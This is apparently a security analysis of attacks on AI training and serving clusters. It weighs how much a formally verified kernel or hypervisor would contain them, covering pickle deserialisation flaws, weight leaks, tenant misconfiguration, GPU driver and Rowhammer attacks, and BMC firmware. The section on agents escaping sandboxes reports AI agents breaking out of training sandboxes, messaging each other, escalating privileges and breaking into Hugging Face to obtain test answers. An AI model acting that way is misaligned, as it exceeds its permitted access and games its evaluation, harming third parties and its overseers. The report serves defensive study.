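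A format such as JSON can describe only data, such as numbers, text and lists. A pickle also contains instructions for rebuilding an object, which the receiving program carries out as it loads the pickle. These instructions can name a Python function and the values to call it with. To rebuild a date, for example, the pickle would name the function that creates dates and supply the year, month and day. But the sender can also name a function that runs operating-system commands, and loading the pickle then runs the sender's command with all the rights of the receiving program. CERT/CC, a US center that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, strongly discourages using pickle for this reason.

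The risk is small if only trusted senders can connect, but severe otherwise. In 2024 Oligo found that Meta's Llama Stack accepted pickles over ZeroMQ, a messaging library, without authentication. Meta switched to JSON that October. In *ShadowMQ*, Lumelsky (2025) then traced the same flaw through other engines whose developers had copied code from each other, sometimes line by line. The vulnerable file in SGLang, a popular serving engine, begins with "Adapted from vLLM".

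vLLM fixed the flaw by replacing the old engine that contained it (CVE-2025-30165, May 2025). The same month, NVIDIA changed its TensorRT-LLM engine to accept only messages signed with a secret key. Modular moved its Max server to msgpack, a format for plain data. Microsoft's research engine Sarathi-Serve was still vulnerable in November 2025, and SGLang had only partial fixes. Lumelsky found thousands of ZeroMQ sockets open to the internet, some of them clearly on production inference servers. He demonstrated attacks on TensorRT-LLM and Max but reported no victims of ShadowMQ, whereas there is evidence of actual theft through ShadowRay.

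The pattern has proved hard to remove from SGLang. In March 2026 CERT/CC reported two more pickle flaws that attackers could reach over the network, both fixed in version 0.5.10. Another followed in July, in a backup feature where CERT/CC again found an open ZeroMQ socket. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-14890* (2026), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rates it 9.1 out of 10. On July 30 CERT/CC published six more SGLang flaws, none of which had a patch at the time. One involved a filter that checked pickles against an incomplete list of forbidden functions, so an attacker could get around it.

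Another of the six concerns model loading. PyTorch's torch.load function can read pickle files, and its weights_only setting restricts what those files can do. One of SGLang's loading routines falls back to the unrestricted mode, so a model that a user downloads from Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, could run its uploader's code on the user's server.

All of these attacks break the rule that a message or a model file must not decide what the server executes. A kernel specification doesn't contain that rule, because the kernel handles both as bytes in a process's memory. The attacks don't need a buffer overflow in the application, since Python is doing what its documentation describes. Even with a perfect kernel, the attacker would control a process inside the serving engine, whose workers hold the weights in plaintext.

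### Weights sent out on request

The SGLang flaw most relevant to this question, CVE-2026-15978, exposes the model's weights without running any of the attacker's code. SGLang can send its weights to other machines through NCCL, NVIDIA's library for moving data between GPUs. If the operator has set no API keys, anyone who can reach the server can start such a transfer and receive the whole model.

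As with the hijacked PyTorch worker earlier, SeKVM's theorem doesn't cover a virtual machine that sends out its own data. Even a perfect kernel would allow the transfer, because the process reads its own memory and sends the contents over a connection it has permission to use. CERT/CC advises two configuration changes, which are blocking access to the server from untrusted networks and disabling unused endpoints.

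A related flaw in the same set lets a stranger make SGLang read internal services or files on the server, because SGLang fetches images from addresses that users supply without checking those addresses. The kernel limits which files SGLang can return to those its own process may read, so an operator who had given it access to few files would have exposed few of them. But Linux already enforces file permissions, and a verified kernel would add assurance only against an attacker who can break Linux.

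### Settings that join tenants together

Attackers don't always need a flaw in the code. From April to July 2026, the research firm SemiAnalysis tested 32 clusters from 25 companies that rent out GPU servers, looking only for publicly known flaws and wrong settings. *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, 2026) calls a design bad when a single mistake can expose one tenant's data to another, and reports several such designs.

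In the worst of these cases, a provider used vCluster, a tool that gives each tenant what looks like a private Kubernetes cluster, but ran the tenants on shared servers, contrary to vCluster's recommendations. The software was more than two years out of date. The provider had not properly set the rule that blocks traffic between tenants by default, and the kubelet, the Kubernetes agent that starts containers on each server, had a public internet address. Nanos and colleagues identified three possible routes from one tenant to another. They built a working attack using one of them in an afternoon and showed that it worked against a second tenant account they owned. A company that serves open models to the public was using the same servers, so an attacker could have read its users' prompts and perhaps altered the answers. The provider eventually fixed the problem, mainly by upgrading vCluster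 and following its recommendations.

The property broken here is closer to what kernel and hypervisor specifications cover than in the Ray cases. SeKVM, for example, is proved to keep each virtual machine's memory private from the others. But the tenants shared servers, and a kubelet has authority over all the containers on its server. Even a perfect kernel would have carried out the attacker's command, because it came through a program authorized to give it. Giving each tenant a separate virtual machine and control plane would have helped, and the hypervisor's correctness would have mattered only then.

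Another provider gave each tenant a monitoring dashboard that showed only that tenant's machines, but the dashboard fetched its data with a key that could read every tenant's logs and measurements. Nanos and colleagues could see information about banks, telecoms companies and a national intelligence agency, including project names and how busy the GPUs were. The monitoring server was supposed to hold all of this data, so even a verified kernel would have allowed the request.

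The third kind of mistake was in the configuration of InfiniBand, the network that links the servers in many AI clusters. InfiniBand separates tenants with partition keys, which let a machine contact only the machines in its own partitions. One provider had created a new partition for the testers but left the default partition active, and the testers could list 532 names and endpoints, some belonging to other customers. On another cluster, the testers' four servers could not run a basic connection test with each other, although they could find 80 machines on the wider network. A proof about a server's kernel doesn't cover these network settings.

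### AI agents that got out of their sandboxes

Nanos and colleagues reconstruct a 2026 incident from the companies' accounts. OpenAI was training models on what were probably cybersecurity tasks, in sandboxes without internet access. The sandboxes could reach Artifactory, a server that fetches software packages for them. In May the agents found that they could write files to it, and later agents used those files to leave each other messages. On May 26 they reached the internet by making Artifactory send requests on their behalf. OpenAI discovered and patched this on July 4. Within days the agents had found another way to run code there, then gained higher privileges through a recent, publicly known flaw in the Linux kernel.

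Beginning on July 9, agents broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to a security test. They uploaded a file that made a data-processing program return its environment variables, which included credentials. A second upload made the same kind of program run their Python code. About 13 hours later they had administrator rights on several Kubernetes clusters. How they got those rights has not been made public. Hugging Face had no policy on those clusters to reject containers configured for privileged access to the server. It detected and contained the attack on July 13.

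A perfect kernel would have removed one step from this chain, the escalation inside OpenAI's environment. The agents first reached the internet in May without that escalation, but they may have needed it to get out again after the July patch, so a perfect kernel might have delayed or even prevented the attack on Hugging Face. It would not have stopped the first program at Hugging Face from leaking credentials, because the program was allowed to read them.

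Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions said they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected the test environment to the internet. A correct isolation mechanism enforces the operator's configuration, even if it allows internet access.

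### The attacks a perfect kernel would stop

Attackers do exploit kernels. *CISA Warns of Linux Kernel Privilege Escalation Vulnerability Exploited in Attacks* (Abinaya, 2026) reports that CISA added a Linux kernel flaw to its catalog in August 2026 after confirming that attackers were using it. The flaw lets someone who already has access to a machine gain higher privileges. seL4's proofs rule out this kind of failure, and a perfect kernel would have stopped the attack.

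CISA also listed several exploited flaws in AI tools that late summer and autumn. ThaiCERT's *CISA Adds Actively Exploited Langflow, N-central, and Apache Tomcat Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes one in Langflow, a tool for building AI workflows, that lets attackers run code without logging in. eSecurity Planet's *CISA Adds 7 Exploited Flaws as Attackers Target AI Infrastructure* (2026) covers a batch that included flaws in LiteLLM, which passes requests on to AI models, and the workflow orchestrator Kestra. A flaw in MONAI Label, a tool for labeling medical images, followed in November. The Hacker News' *Hackers Exploit N-able MailAssure Flaw While AI Agents Exploit MONAI Label Zero-Day* (2026) reports that AI agents used it to get a command line with root rights.

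An attacker can exploit a flaw like Langflow's from outside, but can use the kernel flaw only after getting code running on the machine. How much the kernel matters therefore depends on what that code can reach. On a training or serving cluster, the first program an attacker takes over may already have access to the weights, the GPUs and the cloud credentials, so the attacker has little reason to attack the kernel. In a pool of sandboxes, the attacker's code can reach almost nothing, so security depends mostly on the kernel or hypervisor boundary, and a proof about that boundary is much more valuable.

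An operator can partly apply the same approach to a serving cluster. If the part of SGLang that receives messages ran as a separate process with no access to the weights, an attacker who exploited a pickle flaw there would gain less. Linux can already enforce this separation, so the main obstacle is that the engines' developers haven't built it.

| Case | Property that broke | In a kernel or hypervisor specification? | With a perfect kernel |
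|---|---|---|---|
| ShadowRay, 2023–2025 | Only authorized people can start jobs | No | Same result |
| Ray CVE-2025-62593, exploited by August 2026 | Web pages can't start jobs | No | Same result, unless someone had barred the browser from contacting Ray |
| ShadowMQ and later pickle flaws, 2024–2026 | Messages can't decide what the server runs | No | Attacker still runs code in the serving engine |
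| SGLang's unrestricted model loading, 2026 | Model files can't decide what the server runs | No | Same result |
| SGLang weight transfer, 2026 | Only authorized people can receive the weights | No: SeKVM's proof assumes no such leak | Same result |
| Shared Kubernetes servers, 2026 | One tenant can't run code as another | Partly: only for separate virtual machines or processes | Same result, because the kubelet has the authority |
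| Shared monitoring key, 2026 | One tenant can't read another's logs | No | Same result |
| InfiniBand partitions | One tenant can't find another's machines | No | Same result |
| OpenAI sandboxes, 2026 | Sandboxed code can't reach the internet | Partly: a specification can limit connections, but the operator had allowed this one | First escape unchanged; the later kernel escalation fails |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Uploaded files can't obtain credentials or run code | No | Same entry; the route to administrator rights is not public |
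| Linux kernel flaw, August 2026 | Ordinary programs can't gain kernel-level privileges | Yes | Attack fails |

### Attacks that don't become public

These cases are a biased sample of attacks on AI clusters. Oligo found many of the ShadowRay victims because their dashboards were open to the internet and still listed the attackers' jobs. Cryptocurrency miners are also easier to notice than most intruders, since they use a lot of computing power for as long as they can. Someone who copies the weights once and leaves has no reason to leave such a trail. Honeypots are similarly biased, because they mostly attract people who scan the whole internet for easy targets.

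The SemiAnalysis tests are skewed in the same direction. Nanos and colleagues deliberately used known flaws, and they tested GPU clouds rather than the AI companies' own clusters. They note that the leading AI labs rent whole physical servers and generally limit the provider to read-only access to their systems, because the labs don't trust the arrangements that the tests exposed.

The public record includes almost no attacks by intelligence agencies, which have the money to find unknown flaws in kernels, hypervisors and firmware and try to keep those flaws secret. The table is therefore good evidence that a verified kernel would have stopped few of the known attacks, but weak evidence about attacks by the most capable states. The Hugging Face intrusion suggests that skilled attackers also prefer to exploit a weakness in an application when they can find one, but it is a single case, and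 the attackers were AI agents pursuing a test score.

Kernel flaws probably matter more on well-run clusters than they do in this sample. An operator who has closed off Ray's interface, stopped sending pickle over the network and given each tenant its own control plane has blocked the easiest routes. Attackers who still want the model weights then have to steal credentials, compromise a supplier or break into a lower layer, such as the kernel or hypervisor.

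## Can drivers, network cards and management controllers get around a verified kernel?

An attacker can take control of a whole server without exploiting a kernel bug, because GPU drivers, GPUs, network cards and the management controller can all reach the server's memory or decide what it boots. The proofs described earlier cover little of these components' code. A verified kernel or hypervisor can still block some attacks through them, and limit others to one virtual machine, when the attack has to pass through something the verified code controls, usually a page table or the IOMMU.

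### GPU drivers and the container toolkit

Programs use a GPU by sending requests to the kernel-mode driver, for example to allocate GPU memory. Because the driver has the kernel's privileges, a memory error in it can let any program with GPU access take over the server, including other tenants' containers. Verifying the rest of Linux would not help much, because the driver could still overwrite the verified code's data.

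The damage is smaller when each tenant has a virtual machine with its own GPU. The driver then runs in the guest's kernel, and an attacker who exploits it gains control of that guest but not of the hypervisor.

A hijacked driver gives an attacker less control under seL4 because it runs outside the kernel. *seL4, Microkit, and Alpine Linux on the Jetson AGX Orin Devkit* (Potanin, 2026) describes a small working example on an NVIDIA developer board, where a separate component drives the Ethernet port and provides a Linux guest's network connection. An attacker who hijacked that driver could drop or alter traffic but could not write to the kernel's memory, as long as the system also confined the device's DMA. Potanin leaves out GPU passthrough, which gives a guest direct control of a GPU, and offers it as work for clients.

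Hypervisors also need a virtual-machine monitor, the program that handles many of a guest's requests to its virtual hardware. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, describes a design in which each virtual machine has its own monitor, so an attacker who hijacks one monitor still can't break the isolation between machines. Neutrality's *seL4 on Big Iron* (2025) presents Atoll, a commercial cloud hypervisor built on seL4, whose threat model includes an attacker who has taken over the management software. The company's engineers also say that seL4's proofs and specification are hard to work with.

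Containers have another weak point, because software has to add the GPU's device files and driver libraries to them. On NVIDIA systems, the Container Toolkit does this as root on the host, while processing an image that a tenant may have written.

In September 2024, NVIDIA disclosed CVE-2024-0132, a flaw in its Container Toolkit. The toolkit checked a file path before using it, and a malicious image could change what the path pointed to in between, which exposed the host's file system inside the container. The attacker could only read the host's files, but could still connect to the container runtime's control socket and use it to start a container with full privileges. NVIDIA's first fix was incomplete, and a second followed in February 2025.

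CVE-2025-23266, from July 2025, was simpler. The toolkit ran a helper program on the host that inherited environment variables from the image. One of these variables, LD_PRELOAD, makes Linux load a chosen library before a program starts, so an image could name a library it contained and run the attacker's code as root on the host. The security company Wiz found the flaw and exploited it with a three-line image definition.

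A perfect kernel would have allowed both escapes, because a root program on the host requested every step. Slides from a March 2026 talk at the Southern California Linux Expo describe how a tenant on a shared GPU server can escape a container and read another tenant's weights from the host's memory. If each tenant ran in a separate virtual machine, the same attacker would reach only their own virtual machine.

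### How the IOMMU stops a hostile device

A network card runs its own firmware. A supplier might ship a card with hostile firmware, an earlier customer of a rented server might install it, or an attacker might exploit a flaw in the card over the network. In 2010, researchers at France's national cybersecurity agency exploited a flaw in a Broadcom card by sending it packets. They took control of the card, then used its direct memory access (DMA) to take over the operating system.

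The IOMMU sits between the devices and the server's memory. *Dynamic Partitioning of Physical Memory Among Virtual Machines, ASMI* (2015) describes Intel's version, which works roughly like this:

1. The hypervisor groups devices and virtual machines into protection domains, usually one per virtual machine. For each domain it writes page tables that list the memory the domain's devices may use.
2. It fills in two more tables, the root table and the context table, which link each device to its domain.
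3. A network card starts a transfer. Its request carries a memory address and the card's identifier, which consists of a bus, device and function number.
4. The IOMMU looks up the bus number in the root table to find the right context table. The device and function numbers select an entry there, which points to the domain's page tables.
5. The IOMMU translates the address through those page tables. If they have no entry for it, the IOMMU blocks the transfer and reports a fault.

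IOMMU protection depends on the software that writes the IOMMU's tables. On an ordinary Linux server, the kernel writes them, so an attacker who takes over the kernel can give any device access to memory. In SeKVM, the verified core writes the tables, and the Linux kernel above it cannot change them. Google's protected KVM, which similarly separates a small hypervisor from the Linux kernel, is moving in the same direction. A patch series on the Linux kernel mailing list, in its seventh version by July 2026, puts a driver for Arm's IOMMU inside that hypervisor, which intercepts the kernel's attempts to program the hardware.

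The property to prove is close to the one in the earlier grant example. Let io[d] be the set of pages that device d can reach, and tenant[d] the tenant who uses the device. For every device d and page p, if p is in io[d], then owner[p] = tenant[d]. Giving a page to a new tenant now takes more care:

```
transfer(p, u):
    for each device d with p in io[d]:
        remove p from io[d]
        flush the IOMMU's saved translations for d
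    wait until every flush has finished
    remove p from map[owner[p]]
    overwrite p with zeros
    owner[p] = u
```

The flush is necessary because the IOMMU caches recent translations. Without the flush, io[d] would no longer contain the page, so the stated property would hold, but the old tenant's network card could still write to the page through the cached translation. A useful specification therefore has to cover the cache as well as the tables.

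SeKVM's proof covers the IOMMU, but seL4's *Verified Configurations* states that none of seL4's proofs account for address translation for devices. Gerwin Klein, one of seL4's lead verifiers, explained on the seL4 mailing list in 2016 that this is because a kernel can't in general prevent a device from using DMA. The proof therefore assumes that no device does, and whoever builds a system has to check that assumption. Without an IOMMU, they have to trust the driver.

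Some researchers have tried to do without the IOMMU. *Formally Verified Isolation of DMA* (2022) notes that not every platform has one and that it slows down transfers. *Secure System Virtualization* (2020) explains that, without one, a verified hypervisor would have to intercept every write to the DMA controller's registers, start a transfer only if the target pages hold ordinary data, and keep count of the pages in use. This could suit a small controller with a public manual, but it is a poor fit for an NVIDIA GPU, because tenants run their own programs on it and NVIDIA doesn't publish its firmware.

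### What remains open with the IOMMU on

The IOMMU usually separates virtual machines from each other but does much less to protect a virtual machine from its own devices. QNX's *DMA device containment*, the documentation for a commercial hypervisor, describes two steps. The host first limits a device to the whole memory of the guest that uses it, which protects the other guests but not the guest itself. The driver inside the guest can then request a tighter limit that covers only the buffers it needs. If a GPU worker's virtual machine skips the second step, a hostile network card assigned to that machine can read any weights in its main memory.

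Transfers between two devices may not reach the IOMMU. A network card often reads directly from a GPU's memory, and a switch on the server's PCI Express bus can pass that request straight to the GPU. A feature called Access Control Services makes the switch send such requests to the IOMMU first. This slows the transfers, and NVIDIA, in the documentation for its NCCL library, advises turning the feature off on servers without virtual machines. Transfers between GPUs over direct NVLink connections don't go through the server's IOMMU either.

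The check also depends on the device putting the correct identifier on its own requests. The switch can reject an identifier that belongs to a different part of the bus, if the operator has enabled that feature. On some boards the IOMMU can't tell devices apart. QNX's *Isolation of DMA devices* mentions Arm boards that don't supply enough information to identify individual PCI devices, and boards with so few identifiers that several devices have to share one.

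Some devices may also keep their own copies of address translations and mark a request as already translated, so the IOMMU skips the lookup. In Thunderclap, a 2019 research attack, a fake network card misused this mark to get past the IOMMU on Linux. Linux's developers responded by disabling the feature for devices plugged into external ports, but not for cards inside the server.

Operators also weaken IOMMU protection for speed. Linux has a lazy mode that batches the flushes described above, so a device can briefly keep using a page after losing access to it. Its passthrough mode lets the host's own devices reach all of memory. Many servers don't use the IOMMU at all, and Ubuntu systems commonly have it off by default. A verified hypervisor could refuse to run with these settings, but a proof of its code would not make them safe.

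Even a strict IOMMU has to let a device write to some memory, which the driver then reads. If the driver uses those values without checking them, a hostile device can attack the driver through a buffer the device is allowed to write to. Researchers have demonstrated this on NVIDIA GPUs, starting from errors in the GPU's own memory.

### Flipping bits in GPU memory

Rowhammer, the bit-flipping attack, was for years mostly a problem for a server's main memory. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) showed that it also works on the GDDR6 memory of an NVIDIA A6000, a workstation GPU that some clouds rent out.

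The A6000 restores the charge in its memory about every 23 milliseconds, and within that time the attacker must open a row at least 12,300 times to flip a bit in a neighbouring row. One GPU thread is too slow because each read takes around 300 nanoseconds, so the attack runs many threads in parallel and times them to the memory's refresh commands. The memory chips also defend against hammering by tracking up to 16 rows in each bank (a section of the chip) and refreshing those rows' neighbours. The researchers hammered up to 24 rows to overflow the tracker, and found eight bit flips after about 30 hours on each of four banks.

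In the experiment, one bit flip was enough to ruin a model. The attacker and the victim took turns on the same GPU. The attacker released memory that contained a weak bit, and the memory manager gave it to the victim's PyTorch program, which stored one of the model's weights there. The attacker then hammered the neighbouring rows to flip the bit.

The effect depends on which bit flips. A 16-bit floating-point weight has the value ±1.m × 2^(e−15), where m holds the digits and e is a five-bit exponent. For any weight smaller than 2 in size, the top bit of e is 0. Flipping it to 1 adds 16 to the exponent, which multiplies the weight by 65,536. A weight of 0.1 becomes about 6,550 and dominates the calculations that use it. Across five image-recognition models, such a flip reduced accuracy from an average of 71% to 0.08%. Flips in m had almost no effect, and none of the eight flips hit the top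 exponent bit of a 32-bit weight.

The attacking program broke no software rule, because it only read its own memory. Even if an isolation theorem covered GPU memory, it would have to assume that stored values change only when a program writes to them.

*GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) used the same kind of flip in a more serious attack, which gave an attacker's program access to all of a GPU's memory. A GPU keeps its page tables in its own memory. The attacker gets the driver to place one of the attacker's page tables on a memory row prone to flips, then flips a bit so that an entry points to another of the attacker's page tables. The program can then edit its own page table and so reach the rest of the memory. The researchers extracted a language model's weights and stole cryptographic keys this way. They also changed a single branch in NVIDIA's matrix library, which cut models'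 accuracy from as much as 80% to zero.

The researchers then moved from the GPU to the server. A page-table entry can point to the server's main memory, but the IOMMU limited the GPU to the memory that the driver had set aside for it. That memory included the driver's own buffers, the researchers explained in The Hacker News (2026). The driver used values from these buffers as addresses and indexes, and some of its checks existed only in debug builds. By corrupting the values, the researchers gained the ability to write to kernel memory and then got root on the server, all while the IOMMU was on and working correctly. The flaws were present in a wide range of driver versions.

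The proposed fix is for the driver to copy everything it gets from the GPU into a separate buffer and check it there before use. If the driver ran in a virtual machine on a verified hypervisor, an attacker who compromised the driver would control only that virtual machine, but that would include any model weights in it.

Two other attacks from about the same time, GDDRHammer and GeForge, work only when the IOMMU is off. Schneier's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* quotes GeForge's count of 1,171 bit flips on an RTX 3060, a consumer card.

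After GPUHammer, NVIDIA advised turning on error-correcting code (ECC), which stores extra bits to repair any single flip in a small block of memory and detect any two. On the A6000, ECC slows AI workloads by 3% to 10% and uses about 6% of the memory, and operators often leave it off. ECC stopped every published attack until Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) got past it in *GPUThor*. They hammered the rows next to the target much harder than the decoy rows and timed the decoys to occupy the chip's defence. On an A6000 they counted about 114,000 flips per gigabyte, compared with 16 for GPUHammer.

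With that many flips, two or three sometimes fall in the same block. Three can cause the error correction (ECC) to make a wrong repair that goes unnoticed, and the researchers used one such case to gain root access with both ECC and the IOMMU on. With two flips, the GPU detects the error and shuts the program down about 10 milliseconds later, which was long enough to gain root access if the IOMMU was off. Preparing the attack took four days, and the final stage took less than two minutes.

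According to OSG (2026), a consortium that pools computing for research, NVIDIA updated its advice in August 2026 to recommend ECC together with IOMMU isolation, which it says can block or substantially limit an attacker's move from the GPU to the host. That holds for the attack with two bit flips, but the attack with three succeeded with the IOMMU on. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* gave November 15 as the release date for the exploit code.

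These results come from workstation cards. Most large training clusters use GPUs with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and the Toronto group found no bit flips on the two HBM models it tested, the A100 in 2025 and the A30 in 2026. GPUThor also flipped no bits on NVIDIA's newer GDDR6 cards, such as the L4 and L40. Different hammering patterns might work on these GPUs, as they did on main memory, but nobody has shown this publicly. For now, Rowhammer is a practical threat mainly to clouds that rent out older cards.

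### The controller that can replace the kernel

A server's baseboard management controller (BMC) can get around a verified kernel by switching the server off, installing new firmware, and starting it again with a different kernel. CVE-2024-54085, a flaw in AMI's MegaRAC BMC software, which many server makers use, let attackers do this without a password. By forging one line of a web request, an attacker could make the controller treat the request as coming from inside the server, and then create an administrator account. Eclypsium's *GPUHammer Vulnerability* lists the flaw's severity score as 10, the maximum. Eclypsium, which found the flaw, sells tools for detecting such problems, but CISA independently confirmed in June 2025 that attackers were exploiting it.

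A customer who rents a server can leave malicious firmware on it for the next customer. In 2019 Eclypsium demonstrated Cloudborne, an attack in which a customer of a bare-metal cloud modifies the BMC's firmware and then returns the server. Reinstalling the operating system doesn't remove the modified firmware. Guo and Tomlinson warn that attacks on a server's boot firmware also become feasible when an attacker rents the whole machine or takes over its BMC.

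### Which attacks a verified layer can handle

The table assumes a verified hypervisor that controls the IOMMU and gives each tenant a virtual machine. Rows about GPUs assume one GPU per tenant unless otherwise noted. Bare-metal servers have no such hypervisor, so most attacks marked "confined" would reach the whole server.

| Attack | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A network card reads another tenant's main memory by DMA | Blocked | The verified code writes the IOMMU's tables, if the hardware enforces them and identifies the card correctly |
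| A hostile device attacks the virtual machine that uses it | Confined | The tables limit the device to that machine's memory |
| A program exploits the GPU driver | Confined | The driver runs in the guest's kernel |
| A container escapes through NVIDIA's toolkit | Confined | The toolkit's host is the tenant's virtual machine |
| GPUBreach goes from the GPU to root | Confined | The attacker gets the guest's kernel, but not the hypervisor |
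| One device reads another directly across the bus | Outside its reach, unless the switch sends the request to the IOMMU | The request never gets to the tables |
| A tenant flips bits in another tenant's data on a shared GPU | Outside its reach | The fault is in memory that the proof doesn't model |
| An attacker reflashes the server through the BMC | Outside its reach | The BMC can replace the verified code |
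| Malicious boot firmware loads a modified hypervisor | Outside its reach | The proof applies only to the original code |

### How well the other defences have held

Operators rely on signed firmware, hardware roots of trust and separate management networks to defend against most attacks that the hypervisor can't prevent. Each has stopped some attackers and failed in at least one important case.

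Devices with signed firmware are meant to install an update only if it carries the manufacturer's digital signature. In September 2025 the security company Binarly described two flaws, CVE-2025-7937 and CVE-2025-6198, that let attackers bypass this check on Supermicro's management controllers (BMCs). The update itself contained the table listing which parts the controller should check. An attacker with administrator access to the BMC could therefore supply a table that pointed to an untouched copy of the genuine firmware. The signature then matched, and the controller installed the malicious parts without checking them. One of the flaws also bypassed Supermicro's fix for an earlier bug of the same kind. A firmware checker is much easier to verify than the rest of the firmware because the rule it should enforce is short: the signature must cover every byte the controller will run.

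A hardware root of trust is a chip, or part of one, that checks firmware before the machine runs it. Guo and Tomlinson recommend it against boot-firmware attacks, and it catches crude firmware replacements. But Binarly reported that CVE-2025-6198 also defeated the root of trust in Supermicro's BMC. A root of trust also can't detect bugs in genuine firmware, so a controller running AMI's original, correctly signed software would have passed the check and still been vulnerable to CVE-2024-54085.

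Separate management networks keep outsiders away from the BMC, and would have blocked the remote route to the AMI flaw. They do less against someone who already controls the server, because the BMC also has an internal connection to its host, and an attacker could reach the AMI flaw that way too. An operator who rents out bare-metal machines therefore also has to restrict the internal connection and check the BMC's firmware between customers.

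To detect bit flips, operators can also watch the GPU's count of corrected errors, since hammering tends to produce many of them. GPUThor found that the counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors, and that three flips in one block may not show up as an error. Memory that counts how often each row opens would deal with the cause, but requires new chips. A more dependable measure today is to give each GPU only one tenant at a time, so that its memory holds no neighbour's data to corrupt.

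## How much damage does a correct low layer contain once the software above it has been taken over?

An attacker who takes over one program on an AI server is usually after the model weights, other customers' data, or credentials for the rest of the cluster. A verified kernel or hypervisor can protect these assets only if it enforces a boundary between them and the compromised program.

### The boundary test

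A takeover usually gives the attacker a whole region of the machine at once. Someone who hijacks a GPU worker gets PyTorch, every imported package and the plaintext weights, because all of them share one process. Someone who gains root in a virtual machine gets every process in it. Engineers call such a region a protection domain, or just a domain. Three steps show whether a verified boundary protects an asset from a particular attacker:

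1. Find every domain that holds the asset in plaintext.
2. Find the domain where the attacker starts. If it holds the asset, the boundary doesn't help.
3. Otherwise, list the requests that the attacker's domain may make of the other domains, because the attacker can make them too.

Software that has been taken over can still do damage through requests that the layer below permits. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this on vLLM in *Here is a GIFT*. They used an old flaw to run their own code in the serving engine, then replaced the function that looks up where each request's cached data is in GPU memory. Their version always returned the location of the first request's data. When two users introduced themselves as Alice and Bob, the model greeted both as Alice. The malicious function only told the GPU which blocks to use, which is a scheduler's normal job, and never read the GPU's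 memory itself. A boundary between the scheduler and the GPU would therefore have let the instruction through.

### The test on three workloads

In workload (a), one owner's training job on whole servers, the framework and the weights share a domain. A malicious package that PyTorch imports can read the weights in its own process's memory, and no kernel would block this. The boundaries between servers don't help much either, because the job runs the same software, including the malicious package, on all of them.

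The owner can limit the damage by splitting up the job. The code that prepares training data is a good part to separate, because it reads files that strangers may have written and doesn't need the weights. If it ran in its own virtual machine and passed only arrays of numbers to the workers, an attacker who hijacked it could feed the model bad data but could not read the weights. The owner could also keep saved copies of the weights behind a service that lets workers add new copies but not delete old ones, so an attacker who took over a worker couldn't destroy weeks of training.

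In the GPU cloud of workload (b), a tenant's weights are in a different virtual machine from a neighbour, so a proof about the hypervisor is valuable. An outsider who gets in through the tenant's own serving engine is in the same virtual machine as the weights, and the hypervisor then protects only the other tenants.

The boundary contains damage best in workload (c), the sandbox pool, because the operator can keep nearly everything valuable outside the sandboxes. It protects only what stays outside, though. An agent that works on a company's code often needs a credential for the code repository, and hostile code in the same sandbox can take it. Connections out of the sandbox can also weaken containment, as OpenAI found when its agents reached the internet through a package server.

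| Workload | Where the attacker starts | Asset | What a correct boundary does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training job | A malicious package in the GPU worker | Weights | Nothing: same domain |
| Training job, split up | Data-preparation code in its own virtual machine | Weights | Protects them, if the worker accepts only plain data |
| GPU cloud | A neighbour's virtual machine | A tenant's weights | Protects them, if the tenants share no GPU |
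| GPU cloud | The tenant's own serving engine | The same tenant's weights | Nothing, though it protects the neighbours |
| Sandbox pool | An agent's code | The host and the other sandboxes | Protects them |
| Sandbox pool | An agent's code | A credential inside the sandbox | Nothing: same domain |

### A red team inside a helicopter

The best evidence that a verified boundary can contain a skilled attacker comes from aircraft. DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran a program called HACMS (High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems) that used formal methods to make vehicles harder to hack. The vehicles included a small quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, an autonomous helicopter with room for two pilots. DARPA hired a red team, a group of professional attackers, to try to break in and find weaknesses.

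The red team began by attacking the unmodified vehicles (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, *The HACMS program*, 2017). Given six weeks, the documentation and the source code, it found serious flaws in every vehicle. It could connect to the quadcopter in flight, make it ignore its operator, crash the operator's computer and then fly the quadcopter itself. It could also crash the Little Bird helicopter or send it anywhere (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, 2018).

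The HACMS researchers then rebuilt the quadcopter's software, using about 80,000 lines of what they call high-assurance code. The red team spent another six weeks on it and found no way to hack it wirelessly. The red team was testing whether attackers could get in, so the result provides little evidence about containment.

The researchers divided the quadcopter's mission computer, which communicates with the ground, into two partitions on seL4. One contained the security-critical code. The other ran ordinary Linux, with an unverified camera application and access to the camera and WiFi hardware. Boeing set up the Little Bird in a similar way. In the next round, DARPA gave the red team all the source code and root access to the Linux partition, so the team could run anything there.

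After six weeks the team had not broken out of the partition or disrupted the operation of either vehicle. In one test it attacked from inside the quadcopter during a flight and destroyed the camera application, but the quadcopter kept flying normally.

DARPA later repeated the test on the Little Bird in flight. In February 2017 the helicopter flew a route near Mesa, Arizona, with a safety pilot on board, while malicious camera software and a virus from a maintenance worker's USB stick attacked the mission computer. The pilot never had to touch the controls. Kathleen Fisher, who led HACMS, says in an interview for The Cognitive Revolution's *The Great Security Update* that the red team kept crashing the camera partition and the rest of the system kept restarting it.

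The kernel was only part of the reason. Klein and colleagues describe how the engineers changed the Little Bird's mission computer:

1. They moved the whole original system into one virtual machine on seL4. This added no security, because everything was still in one domain.
2. They split it into several parts with narrow connections: one virtual machine for the camera and WiFi, another for communicating with the ground, and a separate component for the network.
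3. They rewrote the ground communication, cryptography and mission-management code as small components that run directly on seL4, without Linux. The camera and WiFi stayed in their Linux virtual machine.

After this, the attacker's partition held nothing that the helicopter needed to fly. On the quadcopter, which had a similar design, the Linux partition could reach the rest of the system only by sending messages to the cryptography component, which held the keys and forwarded only authenticated commands to the flight computer. On the Little Bird, a hijacked camera partition could at worst send false data to the mission manager, so the mission manager had to check what it received.

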